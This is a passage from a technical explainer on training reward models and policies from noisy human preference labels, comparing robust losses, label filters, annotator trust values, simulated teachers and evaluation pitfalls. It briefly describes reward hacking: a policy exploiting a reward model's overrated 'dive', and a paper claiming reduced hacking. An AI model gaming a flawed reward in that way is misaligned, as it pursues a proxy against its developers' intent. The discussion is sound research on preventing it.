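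The unbiased loss subtracts the expected contribution of the flips. At a reward difference of 2, it is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. When 20% of labels are flipped, it averages 0.127, the same as the ordinary loss on a clean label.

| Loss, with a flip rate of 0.2 | Correct label at $d=2$ | Flipped label at $d=2$ | Pull of a flipped label at $d=10$ | Estimate when the true difference is 2 |
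|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Mixture | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.0001 | 2.00 |
| Unbiased | −0.54 | 2.79 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The weakness of the unbiased loss is that it has no lower bound. A correct label contributes −10 when the reward difference is 30 and −100 when it is 300. The gradient of each label's loss with respect to the difference always has a magnitude of at least one third, and following it always moves the difference in the label's direction. Flipped labels on similar pairs normally limit the differences, but a network large enough to memorise each pair separately can keep lowering the loss indefinitely.

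Like discarding ties, the ordinary loss and smoothing distort reward differences unevenly, which can change which policy is best. Flipped labels compress large differences much more than small ones, so under either loss, five gains of 0.5 are enough to offset a drop of 5, when it should take ten.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the unbiased loss on film-review text and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, after flipping some labels themselves. It performed better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing. They flipped labels at a constant rate, as the loss assumes, so the tests show how well the correction works under ideal conditions.

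They also prove a bound on the error of the trained policy, for a simple class of policies and data that cover the relevant responses well. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. Keeping the bound the same takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times as many at 0.4 and infinitely many at 0.5. Experiments fit the general pattern. When Yang and colleagues flipped labels in four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, every preference-based method got worse as the rate approached 50%, and the lead of their own method shrank.

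### Getting the rate wrong

In practice nobody knows the flip rate, and overestimating it does more damage than underestimating it. The next table keeps the true difference at 2 and the true flip rate at 0.2 but varies the rate that the loss assumes. It shows the estimates of the difference that many labels would produce.

| Assumed flip rate | Label smoothing | Mixture or unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|
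| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | No finite value |

An assumed noise rate of 0.1 corrects part of the error. At 0.3, the correction assumes that at least 30% of the labels favour the worse segment, even if nobody prefers it. Only 27% do, so no reward difference between the segments is large enough to fit the data, and training keeps widening it. The mixture loss widens it ever more slowly because its gradients fade, while those of the unbiased loss do not.

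Errors that fall mainly on ambiguous queries cause this kind of overestimate. In the earlier example, two annotators answered half the queries perfectly and guessed on the rest, and their agreement suggested a flip rate of 15%. Correcting for that rate would push the differences up without limit on the obvious half, where the real rate was zero, and change nothing on the other half, because an even split stays even. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, which avoids a separate estimate but still applies a single rate to every pair.

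### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

*RIME*, from 2024, needs no flip rate because it judges each label by how badly the current reward model fits it. The reasoning starts from a bound. Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds 0.1, which means that the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least 0.905. The reversed answer then has a probability of at most 0.095, so a reversed label has a loss of at least 2.35. The algorithm builds on this gap:

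1. Before any labels arrive, the agent explores and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward model learns to predict that reward, a "warm start" that gives the filter something better than random scores to begin with.
2. At each training step, the system sets a threshold of $-\log\rho+\rho/2+\beta_t s$. Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1, so the filter is more tolerant at first.
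3. The system keeps labels whose loss is below the threshold.
4. It reverses labels whose loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gave the recorded answer a probability below 0.1%.
5. It trains on the kept and reversed labels and leaves out the rest.

The paper compares this with other remedies, all added to PEBBLE, when a simulated teacher gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. The first two columns show total reward, and the others show the success rate.

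| Addition to PEBBLE | Two-legged walk | Four-legged walk | Press a button | Hammer a nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| *RIME* | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Results varied widely between runs, and dropping the labels with the highest loss did nearly as well on two of the four tasks. The test was also unfavourable to label smoothing because it used a strength that corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, when the real rate was 30%. However, stronger smoothing would have shrunk the reward differences further.

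Each part of the method contributed at this error rate. On the two-legged walk, the average reward fell from 741 to 693 without the reversals, to 492 without the lower threshold and to 457 without the warm start. It also fell to 493 when the full method had 500 labels instead of 1,000.

Five students with no background in robotics taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, with no guidance beyond the goal. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. With 100 labels, the method still produced consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the contradictions had been independent flips, the scaling in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound would make 100 such labels only as informative as about four clean ones. The success suggests that many contradictions fell on close pairs, where they do little harm, or that the students shared a consistent idea of a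 good backflip that differed from the experts' formula.

The filter depends on a gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels, which is small for close pairs. At a predicted difference of 0.1, a correct label has a loss of 0.64 and a reversed one 0.74, so both stay in the data. The filter can also fail when the model is confident but wrong. If the correct labels about the hot pan in the earlier example had losses above 6.9, the system would reverse them and train the robot to prefer touching the pan.

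*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a simpler, related method. It fits the reward model to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels that the model can fit best and ignores the rest. The method never reverses a label, but it requires $\varepsilon$ to be known in advance.

### Giving each label an outlier term

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but let the model explain some of them away. Label $i$ has its own term $\delta_i$, and the probability of the recorded answer is $\sigma(d_i+\delta_i)$. A penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$ discourages the model from using the term. For a fixed reward model, the best value is

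$$\delta_i=\max\big(\log(1/\lambda-1)-d_i,\;0\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the logarithm is 1.39. If the recorded winner leads by 3, $\delta_i$ is zero and the label affects training as usual. If it trails by 2, $\delta_i$ is 3.39, which raises the sum to 1.39 and reduces the label's pull from 0.88 to 0.2. In effect, the method caps every label's pull at $\lambda$. It doesn't require a flip rate, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$.

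The cap also affects honest disagreement. If 60% of people prefer one segment and 40% the other, the ordinary loss gives a reward difference of 0.41. With $\lambda=0.2$ the difference becomes 1.87, because near zero all labels have gradients of the same capped size, so the majority labels increase the difference until their own gradients are small enough to balance the minority's. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.8 restores 0.41 but allows a contrary label a gradient magnitude of up to 0.8.

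In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues corrupted the labels in three ways. One simulated annotator had a low rationality constant, another gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and a third reversed the labels on the clearest pairs. The outlier terms improved on the ordinary loss in nearly every condition, though the ranges of results often overlapped. With $\beta=1/2$, the policy for a simulated four-legged robot reached 85% of the return achieved by training on the true reward, compared with 67% for the ordinary loss. When a quarter of the labels were reversals on the clearest pairs, it reached 26% with the outlier terms and 21% with the ordinary loss. They tuned their settings using the policies' true returns, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown.

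They also fine-tuned a language model on two public datasets without adding errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model on 800 prompts. For dialogue, the win rate was 64.1% with outlier terms and 59.9% with ordinary DPO; for summaries, it was 62.1% and 57.7%. Removing suspect pairs and training again did slightly better than outlier terms on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice the computation.

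The outlier terms flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. For the same dialogue dataset, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels are noisy. This gap is a reason not to treat the share of flagged labels as an error rate, since that share depends on $\lambda$ and on what the model can fit.

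Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, wrong labels could increase from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. A constant flip rate of even 1% breaks this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty at $1/n$ in a loss averaged over $n$ labels. At that setting, raising any $\delta_i$ by 1 increases the penalty by $1/n$ and reduces the rest of the loss by less than $1/n$, so every outlier term stays at zero and the method reduces to the ordinary loss. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training tolerates a few errors, but does not explain why outlier terms did better in the experiments.

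Two other methods limit the influence of single labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds a parameter to DPO that changes how much each pair counts, and notes that it may need tuning for each dataset. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, learn a common representation of the preferred segments and reward behaviour for resembling it. Their rewards correlated better with the true rewards than those of competing methods at several error rates. Such a method may struggle when both segments in many queries are bad, because the preferred set then contains many failures.

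### A bounded loss

A loss can also limit errors through its shape alone. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose

$$1-\tanh(\alpha d),$$

where $d$ is again the recorded winner's lead and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. The loss always lies between 0 and 2, and the losses for a label and its reverse add up to exactly 2. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the average loss is $1-(1-2\varepsilon)\tanh(\alpha d)$. Flips make this curve flatter, but they don't change which values of $d$ are best, so the loss needs no estimate of $\varepsilon$.

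Muslimani and colleagues extend this to flip rates that differ between queries, as long as every rate is below 50%. Their proof takes $\alpha$ to infinity, where the loss counts wrongly ranked pairs. They also assume that some reward function can rank every clean training pair correctly, which would not hold if annotators sincerely had opposite preferences on the same pair.

The drawback of this tolerance is that the loss provides little information about how much better one segment is than another. In the limit, any reward function that ranks all the pairs correctly is optimal, whether it puts a near miss 0.1 or 10 points above a crash. An agent needs the size of these differences to weigh many small gains against one large penalty.

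Reward models trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with the ordinary loss in three standard control tasks, and they captured differences in driving style better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. At $\alpha=1/2$, the formula is the same as the mean absolute error that *RIME* included in its comparison. In that comparison, mean absolute error more than tripled the success rate for pressing a button but hardly improved the two-legged walk, so its benefits depend strongly on the task.

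### A trust value for each annotator

If the project records who gave each label, it can learn how reliable each annotator is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the model in the fourth row of the earlier table and learns each annotator's trust value $\alpha_k$ together with the reward. Suppose $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the reward model scores segment 1 higher than segment 2 by 2. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to $\alpha_k$ is then 0.24 if the annotator picks segment 1, which raises $\alpha_k$, and −1.76 if the annotator picks segment 2, which lowers it. An annotator who answers at random ends up with a value near zero, and one who is consistently wrong gets a negative value, which reverses their labels. Annotators don't need to answer the same queries.

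Labels alone are not enough to determine which annotators are reliable. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data fit equally well whether the majority or the minority is right. Training starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator, which lets the larger group determine the sign. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the learned sign was correct in about 99% of settings. On four simulated control tasks, the method outperformed three earlier ones, including *RIME*.

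A negative trust value makes sense for a saboteur or someone who has confused the two keys, but it is much harder to justify for people who sincerely hold a minority view. In the earlier school example, the method can assign negative trust to the 40 people who prefer the slower car and count their answers as support for the faster one. A single number per person also can't describe someone who agrees with the others about collisions but not about speed. A team should therefore talk to any annotator with a negative value before reversing their labels.

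### When ordinary training survives noise

Some datasets need no correction at all. Im and Li prove that ordinary preference optimisation can rank new pairs almost perfectly despite many flipped labels, if the data are clear enough. They study two groups of prompts, for which the opposite answers are correct. Inside the language model, each prompt becomes a vector, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the vectors in a group cluster. For $N$ labels, the result covers flip rates up to

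$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 labels shrinks the gap below 50% about eightfold. If $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gap grows sevenfold. Well-separated groups and plenty of data therefore allow flip rates close to one half, while overlapping groups need far more labels. The result covers DPO and two related losses, and a similar one holds when errors follow a rationality constant.

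The proof covers only a limited number of training steps, before the model can memorise individual wrong labels. Im and Li checked its assumptions on Llama 3.1 8B, using statements that express particular personality traits. The vectors clustered tightly, but such statements may be much easier to separate than two decent answers to an open question.

The theorem also concerns only whether the model ranks the right answer first. This agrees with the estimates above, where a flip rate of 0.2 reduced a difference of 2 to 0.99 without changing its sign. Ordinary training may therefore be good enough for choosing between two responses, even when it distorts the rewards that a robot adds up over a long task.

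### When errors depend on the query

Most tests of robust methods flip labels at random, which may be the kind of noise they handle best. Li and colleagues therefore tested *RIME* against their query-dependent errors, at overall rates of 10% to 40%, on simulated walking, running and manipulation tasks. Some of these errors harmed it much more than random flips did. In most settings, methods with no protection against noise did better than *RIME*. When language models supplied the labels, their errors depended on the query in a similar way.

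A filter can fail on the version that flips the closest pairs. If this version reverses labels wherever the predicted difference is below 1, none of those labels can have a loss above 1.31 at the moment of the flip. With the trusted loss of 0.1 from the earlier example, the threshold is at least 2.35, so every wrong label passes. Meanwhile, the filter may still discard or reverse correct labels that the model hasn't yet learned to predict, which could explain why methods without a filter performed better.

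Some query-dependent errors are easier to handle than random ones. On the two-legged walk, the filter worked better on torque-related errors than on random flips, and its advantage grew with the error rate. This may be because two segments with very different torques also differ clearly in reward, which makes a wrong label easier to detect.

These results also show a limit of the bounded loss. Its guarantee requires an error rate below 50% on every query, but a noise model that reverses the labels of all the closest pairs has an error rate of 100% on those pairs. People who guess have an error rate of 50%, so their labels give no information about the pair but favor neither option on average.

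### Bayesian reward models

Unlike the methods so far, which produce a single score for each response, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents the score as uncertain. Each response has a list of hidden features $\theta$, and a list $\Phi$, shared by all responses, contains the weight of each feature. The reward is $\theta^\top\Phi$. Neither list can contain negative numbers. Under the prior, most entries are close to zero, and training penalizes departures from this prior. A feature that explains only a few odd labels is therefore unlikely to get a large weight.

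Duan and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking and worked better on unfamiliar data. But the model still treats answers as ordinary Bradley-Terry choices given the rewards, so it doesn't account separately for a slip on a clear pair. A penalty on rarely useful features may also fail to remove the effect of a habit shared by many annotators. If most of them favour longer responses, for example, length explains thousands of labels.

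### When most labels on a pair are wrong

Robust losses can make a shared mistake worse. In the previous section's example, a misleading camera angle led annotators to pick the worse clip 90% of the time. The table shows the reward difference each loss would learn from many such labels, and from a pair where people sincerely split 60–40. The flip-rate methods assume a rate of 0.1.

| Loss | Lead of the worse clip after a 90–10 split | Lead of the favourite after a 60–40 split |
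|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Label smoothing | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| Mixture or unbiased | No finite value | 0.51 |
| Outlier terms, $\lambda=0.2$ | 3.78 | 1.87 |
| Bounded loss | No finite value | No finite value |

Only label smoothing makes the reward model less confident in the worse clip. The other corrections treat labels from the 10% of annotators who were not misled by the camera angle as noise, which makes the model more confident in that clip. A filter would have the same effect once the model had learned the majority's answer, and annotators who often disagreed with that answer would be trusted less.

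Labeling mistakes can produce the same 90–10 split even when everyone shares the same preference, so no loss can distinguish the two cases from these labels alone. Footage from a second camera could distinguish them.

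## How bad labels affect the policy, and how to test it

A wrong label does harm only if it changes what the trained agent does. The losses in the previous section are mostly designed to recover the right reward differences, but a policy can be dangerous even when its reward model has few errors, or good when it has many. Researchers therefore have to train policies on faulty labels and see how the policies behave.

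### From labels to behaviour

Random labelling errors partly cancel out, so a reward model can rank more pairs correctly than the labels it was trained on. Testing it on labels with the same error rate doesn't show this. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly agrees with only 77% of the labels (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), and a perfect one agrees with 80%.

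Accuracy on test pairs is also weak evidence of how well the policy will perform. Suppose every test pair shows a robot standing, stumbling or walking, and the reward model ranks them all correctly. It gives walking a score of 5, but it gives 8 to a dive across the floor that no annotator saw and that should score −5. Its accuracy is 100%, but a policy that maximises its score will dive. Another reward model ranks the clips at random when both show a fall, which happens in 40% of the test pairs, and ranks the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, but the order of the falls no longer matters once the agent can walk.

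Training makes errors like the dive more likely to surface because it pushes the policy toward high scores. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The behaviour with the highest score is then overrated by 2.5 points on average. With 1,000 behaviours, the average rises to 3.2 points, so a wider search finds larger errors even though the reward model is no less accurate.

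If annotators keep answering queries during training, the dive will appear in later clips and they can rate it lower. If they label only a fixed set of recordings, it may go unnoticed until the policy runs.

Yang and colleagues compared learned rewards with true ones on two tasks for a two-legged robot. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and policies chosen with them performed much worse than those chosen with the true rewards.

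A policy can also be poor even when the labels are good. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, cite a proof that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and yet give the learning algorithm almost no gradient to follow. For example, if the reward model scores all the ways of lying on the ground nearly the same, an agent that has only ever lain on the ground can't tell which movements bring it closer to walking.

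### The simulated teacher in B-Pref

To test the whole chain from label to policy, many researchers use the simulated teacher that Lee and colleagues built for their benchmark. The teacher knows the task's true reward, so researchers can add faults to its answers and measure what they do. It answers each query in four steps:

1. It adds up the true rewards in each segment. If even the higher total is below the skip threshold, it skips the query.
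2. If the two totals differ by less than the tie threshold, it declares a tie, which the system records as a half-and-half label.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random. The probability of preferring segment 1 is $\sigma(\beta(G_1-G_2))$, where $G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$ is a weighted total of the rewards over the segment's $H$ steps.
4. It reverses that preference with probability $\varepsilon$.

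The constant $\beta$ is the rationality constant from the previous section, and $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. With $\gamma=0.9$ and segments of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, and the first step has about 0.6% of the last step's weight. A fall at the start of a segment therefore hardly affects the teacher's answer.

Lee and colleagues define a perfect teacher and five others, each of which differs from it in one setting.

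| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None ($\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0$, both thresholds 0) | Always names the segment with the higher total |
| Stochastic | $\beta=1$ | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the pair |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines pairs in which both segments earn little |
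| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Declares ties on close pairs |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma=0.9$ | Judges mainly by the end of each clip |

Each threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a segment, so it changes with the agent's performance. If the policy earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is 2.5. Early in training, when the policy earns almost nothing, the threshold is close to zero and the teacher hardly ever skips. Human annotators would probably skip most often at that stage, because nearly every clip shows a failure.

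The moving thresholds also help explain why the paper's results section describes skips of similar behaviour, although the algorithm skips pairs with low reward. If rewards are never negative, two segments that both earn less than 2.5 must also differ by less than 2.5, so the Equal teacher would call a tie on every pair that the Skip teacher declines. But the Skip teacher still ranks two high-reward segments whose rewards are that close.

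The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. At $\beta=1$, it picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the segments' total rewards differ by 1 point. Multiplying every reward in the task by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the same pair now differs by 10 points and the error rate falls to 0.005%. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different error rates on different tasks.

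How to interpret the Skip teacher's good results also depends on whether skipped queries count toward the query budget. In the published pseudocode, each session has a fixed number of queries and no step replaces a skipped one, so skipped queries do count. The paper does not state whether the released program works the same way. If it does, the Skip teacher supplied fewer labels than the perfect teacher, which makes its results more impressive. If the program replaces skipped queries, the Skip teacher supplied as many labels as the perfect teacher, but on better pairs.

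### Results by teacher

Lee and colleagues tested two learning systems, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 system, on four tasks. A two-legged and a four-legged robot had to walk, and a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a target area. The systems could make 500 to 2,000 queries on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. At 1,000 queries, the Mistake teacher gives about 100 wrong answers.

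The walking tasks are scored by normalised return, which is the policy's average true reward divided by the average true reward of a policy trained directly on the true reward. A value of 1 means that the policy trained from preferences did as well as the one trained on the true reward. The arm tasks are scored by success rate. Each setting had ten training runs, and the main result is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs.

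The Skip and Equal teachers led to better policies than the perfect teacher did on the four-legged robot, while the Mistake and Stochastic teachers often led to poor ones.

A perfect teacher may do worse than the Equal teacher, which declares ties, because the perfect teacher names a winner even when two segments' total rewards differ by only 0.01. The Bradley-Terry loss treats that answer like any other win and pushes the segments' predicted scores apart, whereas a tie label pulls them together. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

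Label smoothing brought only marginal gains over five runs with the Mistake teacher, 500 queries and the two-legged robot. Lee and colleagues replaced labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, half the teacher's real rate. Matching the real rate would probably not have changed much, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms because a single lucky run can't determine the result, but it is a poor measure of safety. If one run in ten produced a dangerous policy, the main reported score would leave that run out. The paper's supplement also reports the ordinary mean, which includes it.

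### Fewer labels or worse labels

A project with a fixed budget may have to choose between many careless labels and a few careful ones. *STRAPPER* varied both the number of labels and how noisy they were for PEBBLE on the two-legged walking task. Using fewer labels seemed to hurt more than using noisier ones, though the result comes from one task and three runs.

This fits the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues, under which $n$ labels with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ are worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ clean ones. By that rough measure, 1,000 labels with 10% random errors are worth 640 clean labels, which is better than having 500 clean ones. With 20% errors, they are worth only 360, so 500 clean labels are better. The bound assumes random flips, so it doesn't apply if the careless annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

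The effect of the number of labels also depends on the learning system. Yang and colleagues' method lost only about 10% of its performance on the four-legged robot when they cut the labels from 2,000 to 200. Before it uses any labels, the system trains on recordings without rewards and learns a representation in which a list of 50 numbers can describe a task. It then uses the preferences mainly to choose those 50 numbers, although it also uses them to adjust the representation. PEBBLE, by contrast, has to learn an entire reward network from its labels.

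Yang and colleagues flipped labels in separate tests with 2,000 pairs. On the two-legged robot, performance dropped noticeably only at a flip rate of 20%. Performance fell more on the four-legged robot, but even at 20% their method outperformed every competing method that learns from preferences. That advantage shrank as the rate neared 50%.

*STRAPPER* tries to make up for missing labels by having the reward model label more pairs. This is risky when a small difference is decisive. In the paper's example, two clips show nearly the same straight driving, but in one the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. An immature reward model will label the pair a tie, and the next model, trained on that label, will learn that the collision doesn't matter.

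To counter this, the method takes two unrelated pairs and penalises the model if its prediction for one pair matches the label of the other. This favours confident predictions over near-ties. The penalty helped on the robot-arm tasks, where small movements can decide success, but lowered performance on the walking tasks when the labels were clean. It also discourages the model from predicting a tie when an annotator judges two clips to be equal.

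### Several faults at once

Real annotators can be forgetful, careless and undecided in the same session. Kim and colleagues therefore drew one of the five faults at random for each label in their work on groups of robot users. They tested two strengths, which altered 16% and 28% of the labels, and their method kept most of its lead over the alternatives at both.

The mixture is less varied than it looks, because about half of the altered labels or more come from the stochastic fault, which assigns labels nearly at random. Each simulated user rates one segment at a time as good or bad, based on a score $S$ between 0 and 1 with a cut-off at 0.5. Under the stochastic fault, the probability of "good" is $\sigma(\beta(S-0.5))$. With $\beta=1$, even a segment with the highest possible score gets the label "good" only 62% of the time, so at least 38% of these labels are wrong. A fifth of all labels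 receive this fault, so it accounts for 7.6 to 10 of the 16 percentage points.

Two other faults, skips and short-sightedness, are milder in this test than their names suggest. Skips remove labels at random, regardless of what the segments show, so they only shrink the dataset, by 2% at the lower strength and 5% at the higher one. Short-sightedness affects a fifth of each user's labels, whereas a person who judges clips by their endings will probably do so every time. This kind of test can show how well a method works despite scattered errors, but not which fault caused the damage.

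Kim and Choi report how satisfied simulated users were with policies trained on clean labels and on labels with the benchmark's faults. They compare conventional training, which optimises for each user's reward model separately, with their own method, CurriPO. CurriPO keeps every policy it has trained and starts the next user's training from the one that scores highest under that user's reward model. The table gives average satisfaction for 12 users over three runs.

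| Robot and what users care about | Conventional: clean → faulty labels | CurriPO: clean → faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, speed | 0.341 → 0.311 | 0.514 → 0.386 |
| Two-legged runner, speed and energy | 0.215 → 0.220 | 0.318 → 0.344 |
| One-legged hopper, speed | 0.250 → 0.309 | 0.355 → 0.371 |
| One-legged hopper, speed and height | 0.175 → 0.163 | 0.328 → 0.340 |

Satisfaction was higher with the faulty labels in five of the eight comparisons, but the faults probably didn't help. With 100 users instead of 12, conventional training on the hopper's speed task had the opposite result, with satisfaction of 0.309 for clean labels and 0.244 for faulty ones. The choice of users and chance differences between runs can evidently hide or reverse the effect of the faults.

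The training method had a more consistent effect. CurriPO outperformed conventional training in all eight cases, and it nearly doubled satisfaction on the last task with clean labels. A team that saw only the 0.175 result might have wrongly attributed it to annotator error.

### When an offline test hides the damage

Offline training uses a fixed set of recordings, and its algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the recordings show a robot that walks well, the policy may walk well whatever the reward model has learned. On some datasets, offline algorithms can produce good policies even from wrong rewards. Yang and colleagues call this related problem the "survival instinct" issue, and because of it they avoid using D4RL, a popular collection of recorded robot behaviour, as their main test.

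Kim and colleagues trained their policies on D4RL recordings, four fifths of which came from partly trained or expert policies. These good recordings may have reduced the effect of faulty labels. The labels still mattered for which policy each user got, because users disagreed about style, such as whether to favor steadiness or speed.

The two pen tasks discussed earlier may be another example. Most of the human labels for these tasks contradicted the benchmark's reward, yet Yang and colleagues report scores of 70 and 89 for their method. A policy that had learned to maximise the reverse of the reward should do badly. The training settings include, for the pen tasks only, a term that appears to make the policy imitate the recorded actions, and this may explain much of the score. Imitation can't explain all of it, since a competing method scored only 4.5 and 14 on the same tasks. A run with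 random labels would show how much the preferences contributed.

Poor recordings can also hide the damage from bad labels. Yang and colleagues' main tests use recordings of an agent that explored without a goal. On the two-legged robot, five earlier methods averaged between 232 and 254 points, compared with 763 for the new one. The earlier methods' scores are so low that flipping the labels might barely reduce them.

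Before testing any label faults, a team should train one policy on clean labels and another on random ones. If the success rates are 80% and 75%, most faults will change the result by no more than about 5 points, so the dataset is unsuitable for these tests. If the rates are 80% and 10%, the effects of label faults can show up in the results. Reversing all the labels is a harsher check, because the reward model learns to prefer the worse segment with full confidence.

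### Reading the win rates of language models

Researchers usually judge a trained language model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a reference model. The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes of its own. If it picks the wrong response with probability $e$, a true win rate of $w$ shows up as

$$w(1-e)+(1-w)e.$$

Suppose a model trained on clean labels has a true win rate of 64%, and one trained on faulty labels has 60%. With a judge that errs 20% of the time, the measured rates are 58.4% and 56%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With 800 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is about 2.5 points, so the test can't reliably detect the damage. It would take about 3,400 prompts per model for the gap to reach two standard errors.

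The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the gains from robust losses. Bukharin and colleagues' outlier terms raised the win rate on dialogue by 4.2 points, but that gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two win rates were independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt may give a smaller standard error, because some prompts are hard for both. The researchers added no errors to the data, so the result also doesn't show how win rates fall as labels get worse.

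A bias that the judge shares with the annotators is harder to detect than the judge's random mistakes. If both favour long answers, a model trained on the biased labels will write longer answers and its win rate will rise. Comparing responses of similar length or checking facts separately can reveal the bias, but adding more prompts won't help if the judge stays the same.

### Protecting the policy from a wrong reward

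Some protections work on the policy and leave the labels alone. One is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted starting point. Kim and Choi do this at each stage of their method, and many projects do the same for language models. For a single decision, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\kappa},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(a)$ is the probability that the starting policy chooses action $a$, $R$ is the learned reward and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy does something unsafe 1% of the time, and the reward model overrates that action by 5 points while scoring all others equally. With $\kappa=1$, the trained policy does it 60% of the time. With $\kappa=5$, the figure is 2.7%. The penalty can't distinguish errors from real improvements, however. A rare action that truly deserves 5 extra points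 would be held back just as much.

Another protection is to lower uncertain reward estimates, as Pace and colleagues do for simulated clips. Lee and colleagues train three reward models, but use them only to choose queries and to produce a more stable reward. A more cautious method would also subtract the models' disagreement from the reward.

The discount can't catch a mistake that all the models have learned, as in the earlier example of blurred frames labelled 0. Even one flipped label about a rare behaviour can mislead all three if they are trained on the same data. Training each model on a different random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, reduces this risk. Each sample leaves out a given label about 37% of the time, so the chance that at least one of three models is trained without it is about 75%.

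Discounting also discourages the agent from trying anything new. During training, disagreement between the reward models is often a reason to explore a behaviour and ask about it, but once the policy runs without supervision, it is a reason to avoid that behaviour. A project can use the same three reward models for both purposes if it switches from exploring such behaviour to avoiding it before deployment.

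Limiting the size of the reward also gives some protection, but it can create a new fault. Lee and colleagues keep each step's reward between −1 and 1, which stops one misjudged frame from dominating a plan but also limits the penalty for a collision. For example, an annotator may compare a 50-step clip of smooth driving that ends in a fatal collision with 50 steps of clumsy but safe driving. The reward model can rank the safe clip higher only if smooth driving earns less than 2 points more than clumsy driving over a clip. If the annotators' other answers imply a larger gap, the model can't fit them all, and it may learn to rank the clip with the collision higher.

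### A test plan

The plan below is for a project with 1,000 queries per run, of which annotators skip about 30%. It has not been tried as a whole. It starts with a simulated teacher because we can count the errors exactly only when we know the reward.

| Run | Queries asked | Usable labels | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | The best result to expect from this system |
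| Random labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | Whether the test can detect bad labels at all |
| Clean labels, 30% deleted at random | 1,000 | 700 | The cost of having fewer labels |
| Skips when both clips are bad | 1,000 | About 700 | With the row above, the effect of which pairs are missing |
| The same skips, each replaced by a new query | About 1,430 | 1,000 | What skips cost if the project pays only for answers |
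| 10% of labels reversed at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | The effect of scattered slips |
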